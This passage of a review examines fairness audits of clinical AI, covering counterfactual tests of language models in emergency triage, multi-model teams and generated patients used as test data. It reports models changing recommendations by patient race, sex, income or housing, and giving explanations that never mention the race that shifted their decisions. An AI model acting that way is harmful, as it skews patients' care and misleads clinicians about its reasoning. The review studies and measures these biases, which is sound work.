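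The gains were small, about 17 more admissions caught per 1,000 at the general hospital, but they had few drawbacks. Several conditions were more favorable than in the stroke study. Lett and colleagues split each hospital's visits at random, so the training and test patients came from the same population. Admissions are also far more common than strokes. The general hospital's data include 5,727 admissions of Black patients, compared with about 58 strokes among Black patients in the stroke study's development data. Each method also directly targeted the measure the researchers used to judge it.

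The gains were less certain for the smallest groups. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had only 152 admissions, and among the men, missed admissions fell from 21.8% with separate attributes to 20.6% with combinations. Lett and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 random splits and found this difference significant, but every split reused the same few patients. The test therefore shows that the method reliably helps in these records, but not that it would help new patients from this group.

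A hospital admission is also a clinician's decision rather than a direct measurement of illness, so these figures could hide label bias.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports a result between these extremes, using data from more than 366,000 treatment episodes for opioid addiction. Reweighting, constraints during training and group-specific thresholds each narrowed some gaps, but often increased errors for other groups or made predictions worse overall. The researchers also split the data at random and had very large groups, so having enough patients did not remove the trade-offs.

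Published studies report much better results from bias mitigation than FairSelect's averages show. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, 86% of the 35 studies reported that mitigation worked, including every study that changed the training data or the training procedure. Each study used its own definition of success, and the reviewers suspect that positive results were more likely to be published.

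The two figures may not conflict as much as they seem to, because one is a share of studies and the other is a share of runs. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of narrowing the gap, a team that tried eight methods would have about an 87% chance of at least one success to report. This is only a rough illustration, since real attempts on the same data are not independent, but it shows why a high success rate among studies is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect from the first method it tries. FairSelect would count as a successful study, since its best combinations narrowed the gap. We know its averages only because Souligne and colleagues also reported the runs that failed.

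## Changing the patient's race or income in cases given to language models

The models discussed so far mostly take columns of data or images, and the researchers could retrain them, reweight their data or move their cut-offs. A large language model takes a written case and produces a written answer, and a hospital that buys one from a vendor often can't retrain it. The case may include the patient's race or income, so auditors run counterfactual case audits, in which they give the model the same case several times and change only the description of the patient, for example from "White male" to "Black male". These counterfactual pairs take very little work to make.

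Studies usually report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. The direction of the flips matters as much. If 10 of 100 pairs differ, and the Black version gets the more urgent answer in five and the White version in the other five, the model is unstable but favors neither group. If the Black version gets the more urgent answer in nine of the 10, the race label is probably shifting the answers in one direction.

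This kind of audit measures how much a model's answer changes with the patient's stated race or income. It doesn't show which answer is right, so on its own it can't measure a difference in true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR) between groups. If a model rates a case as more urgent when the patient is Black, it may be overrating that version or underrating the other.

### Thirty-two descriptions of the same patient

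Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest early audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic (Young and Matthews, 2026, *EQUITRIAGE*).

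UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, which is possible only if they recommended one for fewer than about one in six of the others.

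An earlier version of the study gives a better idea of how the effects varied by question. For Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. Nine other models then answered four questions about each case, with 23 different descriptions of the patient and with none:

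| Question | Models with a significant difference | Example of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | 3.0% for unhoused patients |
| Which tests? | 4 of 9 | 7.4% for high-income patients |
| Outpatient, observation, ward or intensive care? | 7 of 9 | 13.6% for unhoused patients |
| Mental health assessment? | 9 of 9 | 73.3% for unhoused patients |

The triage result is weak. Testing 23 descriptions on nine models gives 207 comparisons, and about ten would pass the usual 5% cut-off by chance, while the text names three. But Omar and colleagues used a test that treats the versions of a case as unrelated patients, which makes small effects harder to detect. The larger study corrected for the number of comparisons, and its main differences remained. The mental health result is much stronger in either version.

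Newer models have not necessarily improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on 500 emergency cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever the other details, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined a single complaint and found some effects in the opposite direction. The team wrote 100 synthetic emergency cases, made 34 versions of each, and asked 12 models five yes-or-no questions about every version. They repeated each question ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers. The models recommended mental health referral less often for patients experiencing homelessness, by 7.7 percentage points, and for Black transgender women,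 by 12.2 points. They recommended brain imaging slightly more often for low-income patients, by 4.0 points, whereas low-income patients had received fewer tests in the earlier emergency cases.

A hospital therefore can't assume that an effect found in one set of cases will have the same direction in another. Effects may be more likely when the diagnosis is unclear. In the dizziness study, the differences were largest in diagnostically ambiguous cases and shrank when the case contained clearer clinical information.

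### How often a model changes its answer anyway

A language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Some pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race or income will therefore get different answers even if the change has no effect. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose answers differ, means little without a measure of how often answers change when the same case is repeated.

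*EQUITRIAGE* shows how much this matters. Young and Matthews took real emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a second version with the other sex and a matching name. Five models assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 to each of the 9,346 pairs. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to ignore demographics, and again with the name, age and sex removed:

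| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each one against men | Flip rate with fairness instruction | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 48.9% | 63.5% |

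The two versions differed only in name and sex, so removing both should leave identical texts. The last column then measures noise, although Young and Matthews treat it as the result of a mitigation method. Nemotron gave different levels to the same text almost two thirds of the time, even at the setting meant to make its answers repeatable. For DeepSeek and Mistral, swapping the sex changed the answer about as often as repeating the same text did. The comparison is rough, because a case without an age is more ambiguous and may produce more noise.

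The direction of the flips is better evidence, since noise should cause as many flips one way as the other. DeepSeek's answer flipped in 12.0% of pairs, with the woman getting the less urgent level in about 8.2% and the man in 3.8%. With the name, age and sex removed, flips were equally common in both directions. So the label does seem to affect DeepSeek's answers, by a net 4 percentage points or so. The effect was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

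Gemini, by contrast, had very little noise (in a separate test, 2 of 499 repeated cases changed), so nearly all of its flips must be responses to the name or sex. But the flips went in both directions, leaving a net difference against women of only about 1.7 points.

The audit that accounted most carefully for noise found almost no effect of race or sex. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on six cases of their own and most of those models on another 50 written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race among four options and sex between two, either stating both outright or implying them only through the patient's name, and compared each patient with a White man in the same case. None of the 1,386 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238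 differences in rated pain were demonstrably smaller than 0.25 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

The evidence on opioids is less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the data could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more in how often the model offered an opioid. The few differences that were significant within a single model all favored Black patients. Recommendations differed far more between models. For the same White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%.

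One model, Gemma 3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. An audit that used only that name could have reported a racial bias that the results for the second name, Todd Walsh, did not confirm.

This null result has limits. The clinical details explained most of the variation in the pain ratings, and one small model rated each of the six original cases the same whoever the patient was. In about half of the test configurations, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often. The other audits found their largest effects when they asked about mental health in vague cases, where the details constrain a model's answer much less.

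The pain audit included Beam, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released in October 2026. None of the audits described here tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. GPT-5's results are a reason not to assume those models are less sensitive to labels.

### Teams of models

Some developers combine several models on the assumption that discussion averages out individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also removes the effect of a label. They used 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV and five open-weight models, with five copies of one model in each team. A team reached its decision in three steps:

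1. Each copy read the case and gave a triage level, along with decisions on tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental health referral.
2. In two rounds of discussion, each copy read answers from some of the others and could revise its own.
3. A final call to the model read the case and the five latest answers and made the team's decision.

The researchers compared four ways for the copies in a team to exchange answers. Each copy could read the answers of all the others, of its two neighbors in a ring, or of only the one before it in a chain. In the fourth arrangement, all answers passed through a central copy. The researchers ran each team separately on the White and Black versions of a patient.

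| Model | Single answers that changed level | More urgent for the Black version : for the White version | Average team gap, in triage levels | Average team gap with self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

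Before any discussion, changing the patient's race changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the models change their answers to an identical case, so some of these changes are probably noise. But many more of them made the Black patient more urgent than less urgent, which noise can't easily explain.

The teams kept this pattern, and their final decisions rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, by between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level. The largest gap came from Mistral when every copy read every other. In 360 comparisons (120 cases, three times each), the Black version was rated more urgent in 35 and the White version in 10. So even with the largest gap, the label moved about seven patients in 100 up a level, on balance. Hispanic and Asian patients also got more urgent levels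 than White patients in nearly all combinations.

The effect appeared in all twenty combinations, but these are not twenty independent tests, because every combination used the same 120 cases and each model appears four times. The result is still good evidence that discussion among copies of one model doesn't remove the effect.

The evidence that discussion makes the gap worse is much weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that for every model, at least one arrangement enlarged the original gap or left it unchanged, and that this arrangement varied from model to model. Chance could produce the same pattern. The four arrangements are identical before the discussion starts, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086, a wider range than that of its final gaps. Across all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the gap grew in 12, stayed the same in one and shrank in seven, which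 is close to what chance would give.

In a team of five different models, the gap fell from 0.044 before discussion to 0.017 after. This result comes from three runs of one arrangement, so it justifies further tests of mixed teams but is not enough to rely on.

### Why accuracy by group looked equal

For 60 of the patients, Wang and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with the triage level in the hospital's records. The average error was between 0.7 and 1.0 levels, depending on the model and arrangement. It never differed by more than 0.044 levels between the Black and White versions, so an audit that compared accuracy by group would have found no worrying gap.

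Suppose the hospital assigned level 3 to two patients. A model assigns them levels 4 and 3 when they are described as White, and levels 3 and 2 when they are described as Black. In each set, one answer is correct and the other is off by one level, so the average error is 0.5 for both groups even though the model rated the Black version of each patient as more urgent.

The effect was also too small to show up much in this measure. The average errors for the two versions can't differ by more than the average change in the answers. If 8% of answers move by one level, the average errors can differ by at most 0.08, and by less if some answers move toward the recorded level and others move away from it.

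Most of the models tended to underrate urgency, so rating a patient as more urgent often brought the answer closer to the hospital's. In four of the five models, the error measured against the hospital's scores was slightly lower for the Black version. But the hospital's scores are human judgments. Young and Matthews cite a study of matched cases in which Black patients received less urgent triage scores than White patients. If the Boston records contain the same bias, they are a poor standard for judging the models.

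Other group measures can also miss the effect of a label. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek had the strongest tendency to rate women as less urgent, but it was one of the two best-calibrated models by sex. Among patients it placed at the same triage level, the shares of women and men admitted to the hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability when demographic labels change as separate properties that each need their own test.

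Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped either. Wang and colleagues reran two of the teams and asked every copy to explain its answers. The triage level differed between the White and Black versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

### Instructions, masking and self-correction

The easiest mitigation method is to tell the model to be fair. In the study of 1,000 emergency cases, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the results depended on the model. A fairness instruction lowered Gemini's ratio of flips against women from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing accuracy, but it barely changed DeepSeek's. With Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, the flip rate roughly tripled or quadrupled. The new flips went in both directions, so the instruction may have made these models less stable rather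 than more biased. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all five models' agreement with human triage, and Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) told the models in every prompt to judge by clinical severity and ignore race, language, insurance and housing. Their answers still shifted when the researchers added a phrase about the patient's background. The unedited cases had no such phrase, so some of the shift could come from adding any extra text. Cases with a neutral phrase of similar length would have been a better comparison.

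Wang and colleagues tried two corrections at the final step of the team's process: a fairness instruction, and masking, which removed the patient's race from the case that the final call read. Neither moved the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, and the changes went in both directions. Masking failed because the final call also reads the five earlier answers. If all five copies have already put the Black patient at level 2 and the White patient at level 3, removing the patient's race at the final step can't remove that difference.

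In one such case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies chose level 3 for the White version. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, and the final decisions were unanimous at level 3 for the White version and level 2 for the Black version.

They also asked every copy to recognize and set aside its own stereotypes before answering. This widened the average gap in all five models and more than doubled it in Phi-4. It is unclear why. The instruction mentions race, ethnicity and sex, which may draw attention to the label, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

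### Giving each copy a different version of the patient

Wang and colleagues also propose a "diverse-perspective ensemble". Each copy of the model receives a different version of the case, in which the patient is White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or has no stated race. The copies exchange answers as before, and the final call receives their answers along with the case without race. The researchers report that this reduces the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy receives every other copy's answer.

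The 67% to 94% drop is in the disagreement inside the team, after two rounds of discussion, between the copy that read "Black" and the copy that read "White". It doesn't measure the gap in final decisions, which in an ordinary team is the difference between the decision for a Black patient and the decision for an otherwise identical White patient. By design, the ensemble would produce the same five versions for both patients, so their final decisions would be the same apart from random variation.

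The table gives the results when every copy reads every other copy. Gaps and errors are measured in triage levels, and a positive gap means more urgent care for the Black version of the patient.

| Model | Ordinary team, final decisions | Ordinary team, last round | Ensemble, inside the team | Average error, ensemble | Average error, race removed for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
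| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.058 | −0.006 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A fairer comparison uses the last round of discussion for both kinds of team. The reduction is still large, though for Phi-4 it falls from 67% to 58%. But some reduction is to be expected when five copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. When the copies formed a chain, disagreement within the ensemble grew in three of the five models, reaching 0.138 for Mistral. The final decision still could not depend on the patient's race, so this apparent failure does not affect fairness between two otherwise identical patients.

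The important test is in the last column, where race is removed from the text every copy is given. This also makes the gap zero by design, and the average error was within about 0.02 levels of the ensemble's, so for these cases deleting one word at the start worked about as well as building five versions of each patient.

Wang and colleagues argue that the ensemble could still work where deleting the patient's race can't, because real notes contain proxies for race even when they don't state it. The experiment doesn't test this. Swapping one word would leave the same proxies in all five versions, so someone would have to rewrite those too. The ensemble may also make the same wrong decision for every version, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary team.

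### When the label should change the answer

A model should sometimes answer differently when a patient's demographic label changes, because the label can carry clinical information. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its comparisons because they involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease, where swapping the sex makes no sense. Less obvious cases are harder to exclude. For example, lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, so it may be correct to rate her case as more urgent than a man's.

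Chest pain is a more difficult case. Men have heart attacks more often than women of the same age, which might lead a model to rate a woman's chest pain as less urgent. But Young and Matthews also cite a study of patients under 50 hospitalized for heart attacks, in which women died more than twice as often as men of the same age. A flip rate can't settle whether a difference by sex is justified, because that depends on how one weighs the chance of a heart attack against the harm of missing it.

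A reasonable test is whether the label changes the probability of disease once the rest of the case is known. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so race could be relevant when a patient has unexplained bone pain. One case in the pain audit already states that the patient has sickle cell disease, so race adds nothing to the diagnosis. Race also seems to add nothing in the case of the man with a fever after a procedure.

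The same test gives mixed results for social labels. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient who could recover at home if they had one, but can't judge from income whether a patient needs a CT scan. Higher rates of depression in a group could justify screening its members somewhat more often, but not screening all of them regardless of symptoms.

The dizziness study's results have more than one possible explanation. A model may use general facts about a group as a careful doctor would, or it may fill gaps with stereotypes. Either way, it would rely less on group information as the details of the case became clearer. Comparing the model's answers with what later happened to the patients could help distinguish between these explanations. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that made this comparison and found harmful changes in priority when the case mentioned psychiatric history,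 homelessness or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

### What a one-word label leaves out

Clinicians seldom introduce a patient in their notes as "a 38-year-old Black woman". A model can also infer a patient's identity from a name, dialect, address or social history, and from the words clinicians choose. The pain audit cites a study in which stigmatizing language skewed models toward less aggressive treatment. An explicit label may even hide an effect if developers have trained the model to be careful when race is mentioned. Young and Matthews tested names partly for this reason and found no hidden disadvantage, though only for pain.

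Counterfactual audits also hold the clinical facts constant, but in real care those facts differ between groups. In the Johns Hopkins triage data, for example, visits by Black patients more often ended with no diagnoses listed. A language model that ignored race would have a flip rate of zero apart from noise, but it could still miss more illness in patients whose records contain less information.

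## Generated patients as substitutes for scarce test data

Audits often have too few patients in the groups that most need checking. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the smallest group defined by race and insurance had three sick patients on average. Some researchers use a generative model to add synthetic patients to such groups, then test the classifier on those patients. These audits are easier to validate than most simulated audits because researchers can also test the classifier on a large set of real patients and compare the results.

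*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach for medical and financial records. The researchers trained a generator on the available test set, used it to generate many more records for a small group, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They compared this estimate with its accuracy on a much larger real test set. For groups defined by two attributes, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with generated data and 20.3 points with the small test set alone.

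A generator can use the existing data more fully, though the patients it generates add no new information. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 patients in a test set are Black women over 75. An ordinary accuracy estimate for this group uses only those 20. A generator also learns from the other 1,980 how age, blood pressure and illness are related, and applies those patterns to the group.

Adding generated patients to a small group's test data makes the performance estimate steadier. But as with patients generated for training, the result is misleading if the disease looks different in that group. Suppose a model's true positive rate (TPR) is 80% in most patients and 60% in the group. A generator that blends the two patterns might produce patients for whom the TPR is 70%, and the audit would show a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

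Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators from different random starting points and use the spread of their results as a margin of error for the estimates. These intervals contained the true value more often than those from standard methods. However, generators trained on the same patients can share a mistake, which the spread would not reveal. The researchers also warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real patients.

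### Requesting a scan of a particular patient

Recent studies generate scans with diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to real scans, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy scan and a description of the patient. To make a new scan, the network starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise in many small steps, guided by the description at each step.

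In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), the description is a short text that gives the patient's age and sex and states whether the chest CT scan is normal or has signs of COVID-19. The researchers started with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general-purpose image generator, and trained it further on 62,829 CT slices. They left out the description for a tenth of the training examples, so the network can predict the noise with or without one. When it generates a scan, it uses

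noise estimate = estimate without description + 7 × (estimate with description − estimate without description)

The factor of 7 exaggerates the effect of the description, so the scan matches the description more closely. It may also make the scan more typical of the description than a real patient's scan would be.

A text description works less well for rare combinations of age, sex and race. In one collection of chest X-rays, the rarest combinations had only 47 to 92 training images each. The same team's *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator, CompDiff, that addresses this by handling these attributes separately from the clinical text. It encodes age as a number and sex and race as categories. Small networks then turn these into four extra inputs for the image generator, one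 for each attribute and one for the combination. CompDiff can then use what it learned about patients over 80, Asian patients and women to generate an X-ray of an Asian woman over 80.

During training, additional networks have to recover the age, sex and race from these inputs. When the researchers removed this requirement, the generator stopped following the request. A separate classifier found the requested sex in only 51% of images, about the same as guessing.

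The auditor keeps the classifier fixed, requests scans with and without the disease for each group, and uses the requested disease status as the correct label. This creates a new source of label bias, because the generator may fail to draw the disease. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but the disease appears in 95% of the scans requested with it for group A and only 80% of those for group B. The audit would measure a TPR of 76.5% in group A and 66% in group B, a gap of more than 10 points that comes entirely from the generator.

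A separately trained classifier distinguished CT scans generated to show COVID-19 from those generated to look normal almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. A similar check of CompDiff's chest X-rays gave an average AUC of 0.754 across five findings. The checking classifier's own mistakes must explain some of that shortfall, so it is unclear how often the X-rays lacked the requested disease.

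### The ranking of subgroups on chest CT

For the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues needed a real test set large enough to provide a reference answer. They took 644 patients with the collection's usual mix of ages and sexes and added 289 from a set with extra patients from the rare groups. They divided the 933 patients into a large test set of 746 patients (71,037 slices) and a small one of 187 patients (16,761 slices), which represents what a hospital might have. The generated set matched the large one in size and patient mix.

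The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on scans from other patients, repeated the training five times, and tested it on all three sets. They measured its TPR and Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The table shows how closely the results on the generated scans and the small real set agreed with those on the large real set. "Sparse" subgroups had fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set.

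| | Generated scans | Small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of subgroups by MCC | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation of subgroups by TPR | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Average MCC error, sparse subgroups | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Average MCC error, other subgroups | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The generated scans ranked the subgroups correctly on both measures. The correlations cover only seven of the ten combinations of sex and age group, but a random ordering of seven would be correct only once in 5,040 tries. On a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the correlation was only 0.43.

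A perfect ranking still leaves the sizes of the gaps uncertain. In the subgroups with more data, MCC estimates from the generated scans were off by 0.178 on average, about as much as estimates from the small real set were in the sparse subgroups. An auditor could use the generated scans to decide which subgroups to investigate, but should be wary of the size of any gap they show.

The slice counts also overstate the size of the real sets. Each patient contributed about 90 slices, which are much alike, so 1,500 slices represent only about 17 people. The small set had fewer than 200 slices from women under 20, or roughly two patients. The large set was about four times the size, so its reference answer for young women probably depends on fewer than ten patients.

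The ranking by sex and age was also puzzlingly good, because the generator controlled age poorly. A separate classifier found the requested sex in about 85% of the generated scans but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for guessing among five groups. The age figure may be low because age is hard to read from a single slice. But if the generator did mix up the ages, it should have blurred the differences between age groups.

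Using generated scans instead of real ones changed the MCC, which depends on the cut-off, more than the AUC. Overall, the AUC was only 0.001 lower on generated scans. The MCC was 0.047 lower with a cut-off of 0.5 on the predicted probability of COVID-19, and 0.026 lower with a cut-off of 0.24, which was chosen on real patients. Ibrahim and colleagues advise against choosing the cut-off on generated scans, since this would hide the mismatch.

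### Chest X-rays from common and rare groups

The CompDiff study provides a stricter test. Ibrahim and colleagues set aside 28,174 real X-rays as a reference and used none of them to train or select the generator or the classifier. They estimated the classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 labels, for each combination of age, sex and race. They could compare 27 of the 32 combinations, and they divided those 27 by size into three sets of nine.

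In the nine rarest groups, the small real test set had 6 to 47 images per group, and the AUC estimated from it was off by 0.074 on average. With CompDiff's generated images, the average error was 0.023. In the nine largest groups, the real images gave a smaller error than the generated ones, 0.010 compared with 0.038.

For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, the small test set had 51 images and gave an AUC of 0.878 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.93). The reference value, from 211 images, was 0.783. CompDiff's images gave 0.777 (0.74 to 0.82). A hospital that relied on its 51 real images would have thought the classifier worked much better for these women than it did.

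The reference for the rarest groups is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that were 0.095 wide on average. Chance variation in the reference alone would produce an average error of about 0.02, nearly as large as the error from CompDiff's images. The other two generators had errors of 0.030 and 0.037. All three had smaller errors than the small real set, but the study used a single trained classifier, and the differences among the generators are too small to show which is best for rare groups.

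The researchers also replaced an entire test set of 7,039 images with generated ones, and error rates were again harder to reproduce than the AUC. With CompDiff, the AUC averaged over eight labels was off by only 0.010, but the underdiagnosis rate (the share of diseased images that the classifier called normal) was off by 9.7 percentage points. With the other generators, it was off by 23.5 and 28.4 points. A generated test set with an almost correct AUC could therefore badly mislead an auditor who cares about missed disease.

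### When generated patients give the better estimate

These results reflect a trade-off between two kinds of error. Small test sets of real patients give the right answer on average, but any one of them can be far off by chance. A generator can produce enough patients to make chance error very small, but its patients differ from real ones, and generating more of them does not correct the error this causes.

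Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 70% in some group, and the generated patients give 66% however many the auditor requests. With *n* real sick patients, the typical error is the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*):

| Real sick patients in the group | Typical error with real patients | Error with generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 130 | 4.0 | 4 |
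| 500 | 2.0 | 4 |

Generated patients are the better choice when fewer than about 130 real sick patients are available for testing. If the generator's error were 8 points, that limit would fall to about 33. In the CT study, the limit was about 1,500 slices, but Ibrahim and colleagues caution that this number applies to their generator and would have to be recalculated for another.

Combining real and generated patients can give a more accurate estimate than using either alone. With 50 real sick patients, weighting the real estimate at 28% and the generated one at 72% would give a typical error of 3.4 points. Van Breugel and colleagues found that adding generated data to the real test set almost always helped. But the best weights depend on the generator's error, which a hospital with few real patients usually doesn't know.

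The measured gap between groups is correct if the generator makes the same error in both, such as lowering each group's TPR by 4 points. If it instead lowers one group's TPR by 4 points and raises the other's by 4, the measured gap is off by 8 points. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out this error, because it covers only the chance variation among generated patients. Reporting the minimum detectable gap wouldn't reveal the error either, since that also shrinks as the auditor generates more patients.

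### Generators that distort the groups

Earlier work gave reasons to doubt that generated records preserve differences between groups. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) used the HealthGAN generator on intensive care records. The share of Black patients fell from 9.9% in the real records to 6.5% in the generated ones, while the share of White patients rose from 71% to 75%.

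They then trained models on real or generated records to predict death within 30 days, and tested all of them on real patients. The generated records served as training data here, so the results are only indirect evidence about generated test sets. The models trained on real records favored White patients. Those trained on generated records favored White patients in some of the ten runs and Black patients in others. In a second data set, on heart disease, models trained on real records showed almost no gap between women and men, and those trained on generated records showed a larger one.

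All four mitigation methods significantly changed the racial gap in models trained on real records, but only one did so with generated records. A hospital that used generated records to choose a method could therefore pick the wrong one.

Salarian and colleagues found that the generators HealthGAN and MedGAN, like CTGAN, produced some patient groups in the wrong proportions. HealthGAN under-represented 24 combinations of attributes (less than 80% of their real share) and over-represented 26 (more than 125%). MedGAN under-represented 25 and over-represented 17. For both generators, adding generated patients to the training records roughly halved the number of under-represented combinations.

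Wrong group sizes are fairly easy to fix, because an auditor can request a set number of patients from each group, and the TPR doesn't depend on a group's share of the data. Distortions within a group are harder to fix. CTGAN, for example, produced far too many Black men who died, so a risk model that was well calibrated for real Black men would appear to underestimate their risk.

Studies that compare fairness measures directly are more encouraging, although their standard for agreement is loose. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) found that measures on generated and real test sets outside medicine mostly agreed, except for race in one data set. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) used data generated with a formal privacy guarantee and reported average differences below 0.1, which it described as a good approximation. When the measure is a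 gap in TPR, a difference of 0.1 is 10 percentage points, half the gap in the invented sepsis example.

### Generators that have seen the answers

Matching an audit's results on generated patients to those on real patients is less convincing if the generator was trained on those same real patients. Suppose the reference set includes eight young women with a disease, and the classifier happens to miss four of them. A generator trained on their scans may produce close copies, and the classifier would miss about half of those too. The two results would match, but both could be far from the miss rate among the next hundred young women with the disease.

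The CT study has this problem to a large extent, because the 644 patients whose scans trained the generator make up about 70% of the pool from which the researchers drew both real test sets. The perfect rank correlation therefore partly reflects the generator's ability to reproduce patients it has seen. The small real set shared no patients with the large one, so it did not have this advantage.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, generated 24-hour records of vital signs for intensive care patients in 32 subgroups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. It used the records to test models that predicted death or a long stay. With the best generator, the generated records gave a more accurate AUC estimate than a small real sample in 72% to 84% of the subgroups. With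 two other generators, they did so in only 44% to 72% of the subgroups. All these figures may be too favorable, because the reference patients came from the generators' training data.

That study is more useful for comparing generators, since all of them had the same advantage. For the population as a whole, the AUC was off by 0.13 to 0.19 with one generator's records and by 0.003 to 0.014 with the best generator's. A developer who shows that generated patients are useful for training has not shown that they are suitable for an audit, because records that are good for training can be less good for testing. In one case, a model trained on generated records had an AUC only 0.003 below that of a model trained on real ones, but when Ibrahim and colleagues used records from the same generator as a test set, the AUC was off by 0.019.

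CompDiff's audit of rare groups avoided this overlap, so it is the best evidence that generated images can help with sparse groups. But the reference X-rays came from the same collection as the training images. If the recorded diagnoses in that collection miss more disease in one group, the faulty labels affect both the generator and the reference. The two audits could then agree and both be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that image features associated with a recorded race may come from the hospital site or scanning procedure, so the results need to be checked in other populations.

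Another approach builds patients from anatomical knowledge instead of learning them from records. *T-SYNTH* (2025) does this for breast images, with 300 digital breast models for each combination of breast density, lesion density and lesion size. These models don't reproduce the skews in a hospital's records, but an audit that uses them depends on how well their designers understood the anatomy and how it varies.

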